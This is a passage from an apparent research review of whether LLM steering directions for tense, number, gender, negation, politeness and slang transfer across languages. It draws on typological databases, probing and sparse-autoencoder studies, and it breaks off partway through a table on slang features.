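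In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by deliberately corrupting some of the examples, using six behaviours with 800 training pairs each. Replacing up to 40% of the pairs with strings of random characters shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. When they used examples of a different behaviour instead, the vector turned toward that behaviour, and steering with it also induced that behaviour. Steering generally still worked with 10–20% of the pairs corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

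Collapsed pairs resemble the random strings. If 90 of 100 Finnish pairs consist of two identical sentences, the average difference across all 100 pairs points the same way as the average across the other ten, but is a tenth as long. A researcher who rescales every vector to a standard length wouldn't notice that the direction depends on only ten pairs.

Obligatory grammar resembles the other behaviour, but it affects nearly all the pairs instead of a fifth of them. Anderson and colleagues could repair much of the damage by using an average that gives less weight to outliers. Such an average wouldn't remove the English past-tense form, because the few pairs without it would be the outliers.

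A skewed choice of topics has the same effect as grammar. Xenos and colleagues built sets of examples in which about 90% came from one group of topics. Without filtering, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic caused the drop. They also recovered most of the loss without topic labels by keeping only directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. This filter might not help much with the English past tense, because verb form and past time nearly always vary together.

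Consistent pairs may still share the wrong thing. Braun added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and read the activation before the answer. In most datasets, ten pairs were then enough to get very close to the final vector, but vectors made this way steered no better than the others. Some of the agreement among the pairs probably came from the wording of the instructions.

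Choosing examples that separate the concept from the unwanted feature does help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a simple case from image generation, in which examples that contrast "a young woman" with "an old man" produce a direction for age that also changes gender. Balanced examples, which would include old women and young men, reduce this problem. English allows something similar for tense. A storyteller can say "So yesterday I'm walking home", which puts a past event in the present tense, and "if I had a car now" uses a past form without referring to past time. Pairs built from such sentences would weaken the link between time and verb form, but the sentences are unusual and might introduce differences of style.

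Optional words have an advantage because researchers can vary them from pair to pair. In the invented example, the lexical vector (0.6, 1, 0) assumes that every pair uses the same word. With ten different words whose word components are perpendicular to one another, averaging shrinks the word component from 1 to 0.32. The push along the concept axis then rises from 0.51 to 0.88, not far below the grammatical vector's 0.98. So a language with many optional time words could provide nearly as clean a direction as English, if researchers vary them enough. Adding more pairs doesn't improve the English vector, because the same few forms recur in all of them.

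Researchers could also average across languages. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) does this to find the direction for a language itself. It averages the same texts over many languages to estimate their content, then subtracts that estimate from each language's own average. To find a tense or gender direction, researchers would instead keep what the languages share and let their different markers cancel. In the invented example, the average of the lexical and contextual vectors is (0.55, 0.55, 0.5), which pushes 0.59 along the concept axis, more than either vector does alone. But averaging works only if the concept component points the same way in every language, and premise 3 gives reasons to doubt this.

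## What typological databases record, and whether distance predicts transfer

To check whether a concept's direction points the same way across languages, researchers need to know which languages mark the concept and how much the languages differ in other respects. Linguists have collected this information for thousands of languages. Studies of language models often reduce it to a single number, the typological distance between two languages, and test whether transfer gets worse as the distance grows. But two languages can be close overall and still differ in the feature an intervention depends on.

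### WALS, Grambank and URIEL

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) is a database that 55 authors compiled from reference grammars and other descriptions. Its current edition is WALS Online (2013). Each chapter sorts a sample of languages into a few categories according to one feature. Dahl and Velupillai counted past tenses, and Siewierska counted gendered pronouns. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* covers evidentials, which mark how the speaker knows something, and Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* covers polite words for "you".

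| Concept | Sample | Languages that mark it | Languages that don't | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past time | 222 | 134 (60%) | 88 (40%) | Marks it |
| Evidentiality | 418 | 237 (57%): 166 for indirect evidence only, 71 for direct and indirect | 181 (43%) | Doesn't |
| Politeness in "you" | 207 | 64 (31%): 49 with two levels, 15 with more | 136 (66%), and 7 more (3%) that avoid such pronouns | Doesn't |
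| Gender in pronouns | 378 | 124 (33%): 61 of them only in the third person singular | 254 (67%) | "He" and "she" only |

Speakers have direct evidence of an event if they saw, heard or otherwise sensed it, and indirect evidence if they inferred it or heard about it from someone else. The percentages describe the samples, which are not always representative. Helmbrecht's sample includes too many European and East Asian languages, and he estimates that about three-quarters of the world's languages have no polite pronouns.

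Some languages that mark a concept also divide it more finely than English does. Forty of the 134 languages with a past tense distinguish degrees of remoteness. Yagua, a language of Peru, has five past endings, ranging from a few hours ago to the legendary past. A direction computed from English "go" and "went" has no obvious component for choosing among them.

Grambank is a newer database with 195 features for 2,467 languages, though *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023) notes that many entries are missing. One of its features is the question *Is there overt morphological marking on the verb dedicated to past tense?* Swedish gets a 1, for yes, because *diskar* ("washes dishes") becomes *diskade* in the past.

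Researchers who work on language models mostly use URIEL, which converts entries from WALS and other databases into lists of ones and zeros. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (Malaviya, Neubig and Littell, 2017) counts 103 syntactic features in URIEL, such as whether objects come before verbs, and 186 features about sounds. The lang2vec tool provides these lists and precomputed distances between languages. URIEL has lists for 7,970 languages and distances for 4,005 of them, according to *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024).

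### What counts as marking

A "yes" or "no" in these databases depends on how the feature is defined. Dahl and Velupillai count a past tense even if a language forms it with separate words, while the Grambank question covers only changes to the verb itself. Dahl and Velupillai also exclude perfective forms, which present an event as a completed whole, although hearers normally take such forms to refer to the past. Most of the languages without a past tense in central and western Africa distinguish perfective from imperfective verbs. A model could learn a perfective ending as a regular sign of past time, so an English tense direction may transfer more easily to these languages than to Thai, even though WALS lists all of them as having no past tense.

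The evidentiality chapter has the opposite problem, because a "yes" there doesn't always mean speakers must mark the concept. De Haan excludes adverbs such as "reportedly" but includes auxiliary verbs and particles. He therefore lists Dutch as "indirect only", because *moeten*, "must", can show that a speaker has no direct evidence, as in *Het moet een goede film zijn* ("It seems to be a good movie"). He doesn't count English "must", which also expresses how certain the speaker is. But *Evidentiality in German* describes Dutch, German and English as having no obligatory category of evidentiality, so a test of obligation would group Dutch with English.

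The form of the marker roughly indicates how many of the 237 languages this affects. De Haan's *Coding of Evidentiality* lists 155 in which the marker is attached to the verb or belongs to the tense system, 65 with a separate particle, 7 with a modal verb or similar form, and 10 with a mixture. The 155 are the most likely to require the marker, although an ending can also be optional.

The main limitation for politeness is that Helmbrecht covers only second-person pronouns, which excludes Korean verb endings such as *-supni-*. He puts Japanese, Burmese and Thai among the languages whose speakers avoid such pronouns in polite address and use titles or kinship terms instead. A researcher who used his table as a list of languages with grammatical politeness would miss some of the strictest systems.

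### How to compute a distance

Typological distance is often a cosine distance. If a and b are the lists of ones and zeros for two languages, then

distance = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The dot product a·b is the number of features that both languages have. If each language has 50 of the 103 syntactic features and they share 45, the distance is 1 − 45/50 = 0.10, the value Rahbar gives for English and German. His value for English and Turkish, 0.49, would correspond to 25 or 26 shared features. *A study of conceptual language similarity* instead counts the features on which two languages differ, including features about sounds, which are unlikely to affect how a text model represents tense.

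A single feature hardly changes the distance. If the second language lost one of the 45 shared features, the distance would rise from 0.10 to 0.11. A researcher who saw only the distance couldn't tell whether that feature was the position of numerals or the presence of a past tense.

Some of the ones and zeros are also guesses, because URIEL can fill gaps in its data with values from a language's nearest relatives and geographical neighbours. Many gaps arise because WALS authors try to balance language families and regions, so each chapter omits many languages. Malaviya and colleagues tested this way of filling gaps on syntactic features whose values they already knew. Values from three neighbours were right 83% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing the most common value. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*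 that URIEL has no recorded typological features for 31% of its languages and that its method of calculating distances is ambiguous. Khan and colleagues have since added features for 2,898 languages and made the distance calculation adjustable.

Even a perfect distance would be a poor guide to a single concept, as English, German and Turkish show:

| | English | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
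| Distance from English | 0 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| "Came" | Past form | Past form (*kam*) | Past form (*geldi*) |
| "You" to one person | One form | *du* or polite *Sie* | *sen* or polite *siz* |
| "He" and "she" | Two forms | Two forms (*er*, *sie*) | One form (*o*) |
| How the speaker knows | Optional words | Optional words | Past endings *-di* (witnessed) and *-miş* (not witnessed) |

If distance predicts transfer, every English direction should work better in German than in Turkish. The individual features suggest this for gender but not for past time, which all three languages mark on the verb. For politeness, German resembles Turkish more than English, since Helmbrecht's entry for German records a two-way choice that English pronouns don't offer. French also differs from its close relatives, because De Haan's entry for French evidentials is "indirect only", while the other Romance languages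 don't seem to have evidentials.

### Steering across seventeen languages

Rahbar tested whether steering weakens with typological distance. He used XGLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model from 2021, because it covers all seventeen languages in his comparison. For each language, he took up to 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". He trained a separate agreement probe at the model's middle layer on 60% of each language's pairs and tested it on the rest.

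Seventeen languages give 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs, because Finnish to Turkish and Turkish to Finnish are separate tests. For each pair, Rahbar measured how accurately the first language's probe classified the second language's sentences. He also steered the model with the first language's direction while it processed text in the second.

The probes did worse in more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and distance. But four probes failed even in their own training languages, scoring 49.7% in Arabic, 49.3% in Turkish, 43.3% in Urdu and 37.5% in Hindi, where guessing would score 50%. These are four of the five languages that differ most from the rest of the sample. So when the Turkish probe fails on Spanish, the cause may be the distance between the languages, or it may be that the probe never worked in Turkish either.

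Leaving out the four languages weakens the correlation to −0.47, and distance then explains 22% of the variation instead of 43%. Rahbar doesn't attribute the whole drop to faulty probes, because removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which alone would weaken a correlation.

Rahbar also doesn't know why the four probes failed. They had as many training examples as nearly all the others. Basque had the fewest, yet its probe reached 75.5% even though it was the second most distant language. Rahbar suggests that the model may have seen too little text in the four languages, that it may split their words badly, or that languages such as Turkish, which string endings together, may encode agreement differently. But Finnish builds words in much the same way, and its probe scored highest, at 90.1%. The Hindi score is so far below chance that he suspects the labels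 were reversed or the verb was wrongly located.

Rahbar measured the effect of steering on the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart. A language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than a random direction of the same size did. Another language's direction raised it by 2.85 nats more than a random one, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 17. This is nearly half the effect of a language's own direction, although the languages use quite different endings. Directions from another language outperformed random ones in 223 of the 272 language pairs and, on average, for every source language, including the four whose probes had failed.

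### Counting languages instead of pairs

The advantage over random directions seemed to shrink with distance, with a correlation of −0.22. The p-value of 0.0006 is valid only if the 272 pairs are independent, and they aren't, because each language appears in 32 of them, 16 times as the source and 16 as the target. If Turkish were hard to steer for some reason unrelated to distance, this would affect all 16 pairs in which it is the target. Turkish is also far from most of the other languages, so this one peculiarity would look like 16 separate pieces of evidence that distance matters.

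Rahbar used a permutation test to allow for this:

1. Compute the correlation between the steering results and the distances.
2. Shuffle the names of the seventeen languages in the table of distances, so that Turkish might receive all of Spanish's distances. Leave the steering results as they are.
3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled tables give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

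Each language keeps its whole set of steering results in the shuffle, so a peculiarity of Turkish remains in the shuffled data and can produce strong correlations there too. The test gave p = 0.155, so about one shuffle in six matched or exceeded the real correlation. There is therefore no good evidence that steering weakened with distance. The decline in probe accuracy did pass the test, since none of the 10,000 shuffles matched it.

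The comparison with random directions was also necessary, since these tended to have larger effects in more distant languages (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.081), perhaps because almost any disturbance affects the model more there. Without a correction for this, the steering results had almost no correlation with distance (0.08).

With only seventeen languages, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also used one small model, one layer and one grammatical phenomenon. The choice of languages matters even more for the argument from grammar. The seventeen differ in word order and many other respects, but they all mark agreement on the verb, which is the category Rahbar steered. Thai, Vietnamese and Mandarin, which don't, were not included. His result is therefore compatible with the argument from grammar, which predicts trouble only where languages encode that category differently,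 and also with the opposite view, that models represent agreement in a common form and grammar makes no difference.

### Language vectors

Models learn something about how languages are related. Malaviya and colleagues trained a translation model on Bible translations from 1,017 languages into English, then tried to predict each language's syntactic features from the model's internal states. The predictions were right 77% of the time, compared with 70% for guessing the most common value. The largest gains were for word order, such as whether numerals follow nouns. For some features, including gender markers, case endings and negative affixes, the predictions were worse than guessing, so general information about a language may not include the grammar a particular intervention depends on.

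Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found similar structure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 19 languages, they computed the difference of means between sentences in that language and their English equivalents, then grouped these vectors by cosine distance. Hindi and Urdu were closest, at 0.024, followed by Catalan and Galician at 0.027. Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar but different scripts, so script can't explain their closeness. Other groups matched ancestry less closely. Basque paired with Turkish, Japanese paired with Chinese, and Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese formed a separate group. Kirtane and Huang attribute the pattern to a mix of typology, script and similarities internal to the model.

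They also used the vectors to steer the model. They gave it worked examples of maths problems in English, followed by a question in another language, and added that language's vector while the model processed the examples. Average accuracy over twelve languages rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. It was 63.6% with the vector of the closest other language, 62.1% with that of the most distant language, and 62.4% with random vectors. The closest language's vector therefore gave about half the benefit, and the most distant language's vector did no better than random ones. But the closest language's vector did not consistently beat the most distant one's. It did better in five languages, worse in three and equally well in four.

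These distances come from the model's activations, not from a database of grammar. Each vector represents a whole language, so two languages with nearly identical vectors could still need different directions for politeness or tense.

### Predicting transfer from individual features

If the overall distance hides the relevant differences, individual features might predict transfer better. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, but for transfer during training, meaning how much training on one language improves a model's performance in another. They took measurements for 24 languages from an earlier project and tried to predict them using 387 features in Grambank and WALS.

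Predictions from a single measure of typological similarity had almost no correlation (0.04) with the measured transfer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can weigh each feature separately, reached a correlation of 0.71 for languages left out of its training. With Grambank's features alone, it reached 0.78.

This doesn't show that grammar causes the transfer. A similar model given only each language's script, family, region and amount of Wikipedia text reached 0.62, and with 24 languages the difference between 0.62 and 0.71 could be due to chance. With so many features and so few languages, the forest may partly be learning which individual languages help or benefit more than others. The forest's correlation fell to about 0.41 when both languages in a pair were absent from its training data. The ranking of the most useful features also changed almost completely depending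 on which languages Harmsen and colleagues left out, so their results don't show which features matter.

A researcher can avoid this difficulty by choosing languages by the one feature being studied, but features cluster by region. Dahl and Velupillai observe that the Southeast Asian languages without a past tense also lack inflected futures and a distinction between perfective and imperfective. A comparison of English with Thai therefore involves several grammatical differences at once, as well as a different script.

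Indonesian and Turkish would make a better comparison. Both use Latin letters, but only Turkish has a past tense. The Indonesian sentence *Air itu dingin* means either "The water is cold" or "The water was cold". Indonesian normally puts the verb before the object, as English does, while Turkish puts it at the end, so similarity in word order would favour Indonesian. If an English past-tense direction worked better in Turkish, in a model that handled both languages equally well, the argument from grammar could explain that result, but similarity in word order couldn't.

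## Tense, number, gender and negation

In most experiments on tense, number, gender and negation, a direction or feature works across languages that all require speakers to mark the concept. It is harder to tell whether it works less well in languages that leave the concept to context, because most experiments don't include those languages.

### Features shared between languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers trained it for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which each word has grammatical labels, and looked for shared features in four steps:

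1. Train a probe for each language and concept, such as past tense in Turkish, on activations from the model's middle layer.
2. Split the same activations into features with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Estimate how much each feature influences the probe's answer, and keep the 32 most influential.
4. Compare the lists for different languages.

Overlap here is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. It reached 50% for some concepts, or about 21 shared features between two lists of 32. Concepts that more languages mark, such as number, had more overlap. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

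Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and checked whether the probes still worked. Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages cut the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so the probes for many languages relied mostly on the same small set of features.

Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote, so Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they set one shared feature to a multiple of its highest normal value, for instance to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. This often changed the translation as intended and rarely changed other grammatical properties, but for some concepts it often failed. On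 more natural sentences the output sometimes became nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language.

The translation test is stronger evidence than the overlap, because a feature can recur across languages without doing anything important. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that make a model begin translating. In each of two Gemma models, they found 22 features that recurred in four combinations of prompt, source and target language. Only one of the 22 in each model consistently improved translation when they doubled it and harmed translation when they set it to zero. That feature worked in nearly all of 23 language settings.

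Brinkmann and colleagues' method for finding features may also make languages look more alike than they are. Their autoencoders learned from mostly English text, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English favour features common in English and can lose those specific to other languages. The Llama autoencoder still worked outside English. In English, replacing the real activations with its reconstructions preserved 93% of the predictive performance that the model would lose if the activations were erased. The figure was 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese.

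Brinkmann and colleagues caution that shared concepts are probably biased towards how English handles them. French, for example, distinguishes between two past forms of "speak", *parla* and *parlait*. A "past" feature that follows English might push a French sentence into the past without helping the model choose between these forms. Languages can also share a category but use it differently, as when a noun is masculine in one language and its translation is feminine in another.

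The most important limit is that Brinkmann and colleagues could train a past-tense probe only for languages whose sentences carry past-tense labels. Their results therefore show that a model shares features among languages that mark the past, but not what it does in languages that don't.

### How one direction can serve different endings

One plural feature works in both French and Turkish, even though their plural endings have nothing in common, because steering at a middle layer only has to change the grammatical category. Later layers can then supply the right form for each language. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a feature that fits this account. It makes plural verbs more likely, and the words it promotes most include Portuguese *são* and French *sont* ("they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have").

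Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, examined the step from category to word form. They tried to replace most of a model's layers with one simple formula that takes the middle-layer activation s of a word such as "cat" and predicts the final activation o from which the model produces "cats". They compared versions of

o ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. Multiplying by W alone reproduced the model's own answer 90% of the time on 14 English word-form relations, in the 2021 model GPT-J. Adding a fixed vector alone did not reproduce them. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, in Llama-7B, the matrix alone matched 56% of answers, and the matrix and vector together matched 68%.

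This is consistent with the steering results, because steering leaves the later layers in place. But it suggests that a single added vector cannot produce the endings by itself. The effect of an English direction then depends on what the later layers do in the target language. They can supply a past ending in Turkish but not in Thai, which has none.

### Transfer among languages that mark number and gender

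Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested transfer more directly, using 15 languages and four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. One of their pairs was "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They trained a direction â so that swapping the activations' components along it would swap the verbs:

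h′ = h + (s·â − h·â)â

Here h is the activation for one sentence and s is the activation for the other. The formula changes only the component along â. They then applied a direction trained in one language to sentence pairs in another. They did the same for pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she…") and for questions that move an object to the front ("I know what she saw").

In all three cases, directions from other languages worked better than the controls, such as using a number direction on pronoun gender. They worked less well when the languages were further apart in syntax, whereas steering in Rahbar's agreement experiment showed no reliable decline with distance. Boguraev and colleagues' statistical model accounts for some languages being better sources or targets in general, so a few difficult languages are less likely to explain their result.

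Chinese has no grammatical number, so Boguraev and colleagues left it out of the agreement test. The languages they tested all mark number, so the decline with distance must have another cause, such as word order, shared vocabulary or common ancestry. If an English number direction worked poorly in Chinese, researchers would have to rule out these causes before blaming the missing grammar.

### Tense in English, German and Thai

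Tumurchuluun and colleagues did include a language without tense, Thai, in *TenseLoC* (November 2025). They studied Llama-3.1-8B in Thai, English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. They extracted simple clauses from Universal Dependencies and used software to put each into the past, present and future. One version of the dataset included time words such as "yesterday", and another left them out.

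Their probes could detect tense from the activation at the main verb, even in early layers. Probes trained on one language worked best on related languages. Most did poorly on Hindi and Thai, though those trained on English and German did moderately well. A probe trained on the seven other languages and tested on Thai identified the past tense most accurately and was near chance on the present and future.

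The Thai results are hard to interpret. Without time words, the three versions of a sentence can differ only in particles such as *lɛ́ɛw* ("already") and *jà* ("will"). A probe trained on such sentences may detect the particles, in which case the results give little evidence about sentences where only the context shows the time.

To find where the model uses tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used causal tracing:

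1. Give the model a full sentence, "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", then the same sentence up to "she". Record the probability of "ate".
2. Add random noise to the starting vectors of the words that carry tense, which makes "ate" less likely.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activation at one place in the model. Measure how much of the probability of "ate" returns.

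Restoring the output of the attention step around layer 16 helped most in all the languages, including Thai. Some tense information also appeared in the feed-forward network near layer 15. But the experiment used only five prompts per tense and language, and each prompt contained its own answer. The restored activations may have helped the model copy the word "ate" rather than choose the past tense. In Thai, where the verb is the same in every tense, copying it would require no information about time.

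Tumurchuluun and colleagues then looked for features at layers 15 and 16 to steer with. Inserting the autoencoders trained mostly on English disrupted the model so badly that its accuracy on past-tense questions fell from 81% to 13%, even before any steering. Their own multilingual autoencoders left it at 81%, so they steered with those. Each question gave a time word and three options:

"Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman. A) barks B) barked C) will bark"

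They chose the features using 30 English questions per tense and tested them on 500 more, multiplying the features' strength by 2 or 5 at layer 15, layer 16 or both. They then used the same features on German questions. The table shows the best of these six settings for each tense.

| Questions | Accuracy without steering | Best accuracy with that tense's English features | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
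| English past | 81% | 84% | +3 |
| English present | 39% | 50% | +11 |
| English future | 76% | 87% | +11 |
| German past | 63% | 68% | +5 |
| German present | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| German future | 44% | 44% | 0 |

The English features helped as much in German as in English for the past and present tenses, even though the autoencoders' training text included no German. Picking the best of six settings somewhat inflates all the numbers, especially the small gains for the past tense.

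The features also weren't specific to one tense. All six features selected for the past were among those selected for the future. In English, the past features raised accuracy on future questions by up to 9 points, three times their effect on past questions. Since the time word already determines the right answer, the features may partly have helped the model match verbs to time words in general. Turning the features down had little effect. Even setting them to zero at both layers lowered accuracy on past questions in English only from 81% to 78%, which suggests the model also stores tense elsewhere.

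### Why the German future didn't improve

Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect that word order is the cause. German often separates the two parts of the future tense, as in *sie wird einen Apfel essen* (literally "she will an apple eat"), while English puts "will" and "eat" next to each other. The model may therefore represent the future tense at a different position or layer in German. They don't rule out other causes, such as how the model splits German words into tokens or how often each form occurs in its training text.

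A separate hypothesis is that English and German encode the future less similarly than they encode the past, because the German future form is optional in many sentences. German speakers often use the present tense for future events, as in *Morgen fahre ich nach Berlin* ("Tomorrow I'm going to Berlin", literally "Tomorrow travel I to Berlin"). English allows this too, but in fewer cases. The test would also count a natural German answer as wrong if the model chose the present tense after *morgen*.

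Some results fit this hypothesis. Even without steering, the model answered only 44% of German future questions correctly, compared with 76% in English. With the future features at their highest strength in both layers, accuracy fell to 36% on German future questions and rose from 60% to 69% on present ones. That would happen if steering made the model choose the present more often. But the features selected for the present had nearly the same effect, so the cause could be a general pull towards the present tense. Counting which wrong answers the model gave would help decide between the explanations. If it mostly chose the present after *morgen*, this would favour the encoding hypothesis.

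German is at most a mild case, because it has a future form. Thai would be a stronger test, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues steered only in English and German. Translating their questions into Thai would not be enough, because the verb would be identical in all three options unless they added particles. A Thai test could use a sentence that leaves the time open, add the English past direction, and compare the probabilities of two continuations, such as "I'm still full" and "I hope it tastes good". This would detect a change in the represented time even if the sentence stayed the same.

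### English and Chinese past tense

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared English with Chinese, which doesn't mark the past on the verb. They gave Qwen2-0.5B sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked" and their Chinese equivalents, then traced which parts of the model contributed to the second verb.

Much of the processing was the same in both languages. Attention steps consist of several heads that work in parallel, and heads that copy the earlier verb were active in both. One head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. The feed-forward networks that help produce the past form also mattered only in English.

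This supports a limited version of premise 3, in which a model shares what two languages have in common and adds separate parts for grammar that only one of them has. An English direction that works mainly through these extra parts would have little to act on in Chinese. But the experiment can't show whether the model represents past time in Chinese, because the model can produce the correct verb by copying it, without using "yesterday". The model was also small, and its top answer was the correct verb only 26% of the time in Chinese, compared with 58% in English.

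### Negation

Negation is the clearest case of successful transfer. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed negation directions in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese for six models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each language, they took the difference of means over 150 pairs like "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference at the source sentence while the model translated it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the translation gained or lost its negation, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its meaning.

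Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added negation in 48–100% of sentences and removed it in 77–99%. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, it added negation at least 93% of the time and removed it at least 88% of the time in every language other than English. Random vectors of the same length typically added no negation and removed it in at most 8% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the English direction for three of the models, unchanged, to sentences in four other languages. The table gives the percentage of successful additions, then the percentage of successful removals.

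| Model | Russian | Hindi | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 / 99 | 97 / 94 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99 / 96 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 95 | 98 / 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 92 | 89 / 88 | 96 / 95 | 86 / 89 |

Transfer between languages was sometimes incomplete. In Llama, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones. Llama's English direction added negation to 58% of longer, more natural Vietnamese sentences, while Gemma-3-4B's added it to 93%.

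The directions from different languages were similar but far from identical, with cosines between 0.48 and 0.82. In Gemma-3-4B, one component of the activation was so much larger than the others that it raised the average cosine from 0.64 to 0.96. Setting this component to zero in the direction hardly changed the success of steering, so the uncorrected cosine greatly overstated how similar the directions were.

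Negation probably transfers so well partly because every language expresses it. A model that doesn't track negation will often predict the next sentences badly in any language. The eight languages differ in the form of negation, with one word in English and two in French (*ne … pas*), but they all encode it explicitly. The high success rates are therefore consistent with the argument from grammar, which doesn't predict failure here. They are evidence against the simpler idea that an English direction will fail wherever a marker has a different form or position.

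The experiment also made the languages more alike than they are in ordinary use. For the short sentence pairs, Nguyen and colleagues allowed only one form of negation per language, excluding Vietnamese *chưa* ("not yet") and Chinese *méi*, which also mark aspect. The longer sentences did include *méi*, and Gemma-3-4B still did very well on the Chinese ones. English was the source or target language in all the main translation tests, so they didn't measure how well the direction works when neither language is English.

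Some evidence suggests that the negation directions capture more than the word "not". The models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence with an English word such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 such cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

Negation would also make a useful control for tense. In the better models, the English negation direction works very well in Vietnamese and Chinese, so these models evidently handle both languages well enough for steering to succeed. Neither language requires verbs to mark the past tense. If researchers repeated the procedure with the past tense and it worked in French but failed in Vietnamese and Chinese, a general lack of training data would be a poor explanation for the failure.

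### Side effects in longer text

Most of these tests looked at a single word, an answer letter or a translation, which restricts what the model can write. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested steering of tense and aspect while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote whole sentences in English. When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen, counting only well-formed output. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. Steering succeeded less often when the task called for a different tense, as when the model had to repeat a given sentence.

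Steering often changed the sentences in other ways too. Without steering, Llama wrote about the sun setting over the ocean. Steered towards the present tense, it began "I am a 25-year-old woman", and two other prompts led to similar self-descriptions. A test that only checked the tense would count these as successes. Klerings and colleagues found that the topic changed less when the model had to repeat or convert a sentence, because the task specified the content.

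The timing and strength of steering also mattered. Steering just before the verb turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing", while steering for longer could produce "It was a day". The right strength was 5–25 for Llama and 100–250 for Qwen, whose activations are larger. In Thai, the right moment is harder to find, because a time word can come at the start of the sentence and *lɛ́ɛw* at the end. A researcher who kept the English timing and strength might wrongly conclude that an English direction doesn't work in Thai.

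Klerings and colleagues chose English for its regular system of tense and aspect. They suggest testing whether a model represents the past the same way in "he was" and "yesterday", a test that requires only English. If the two expressions shared a direction, an English tense direction would be more likely to work in Thai.

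## Politeness, informal speech and figurative language

Negation transfers well between languages, but speakers of every language have to express it. Politeness is a harder test of premise 3 because English speakers express it with optional words, while Japanese speakers also mark it in verb endings. Most relevant steering experiments cover informality, style or figures of speech, which speakers convey mainly through word choice and context.

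### Slang in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for features in the model Gemma-2-9B-IT that represent informal speech. A feature that responds to the word "dude" might represent only that word, so they chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". They collected 8,621 such examples in English, Hebrew and Russian.

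For each of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features, they computed

Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One feature was active on 59.9% of English slang tokens and 7.8% of literal ones, a difference (Δ) of 52 percentage points. Kialy and colleagues compared the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on exactly two, and 210 were on only one, so most slang features were specific to one language. But ten shared features is more than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists never shared more than seven features, and shared fewer than one on average.

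The researchers steered the model by averaging the directions of the ten shared features and adding a multiple of that average to its activations while it completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. A negative correlation in the table means that the text became less formal as the steering towards slang became stronger.

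| Language | Source of the features? | Main grammatical sign of politeness to the hearer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | None | −0.51 |
| Russian | Yes | Polite "you" | −0.51 |
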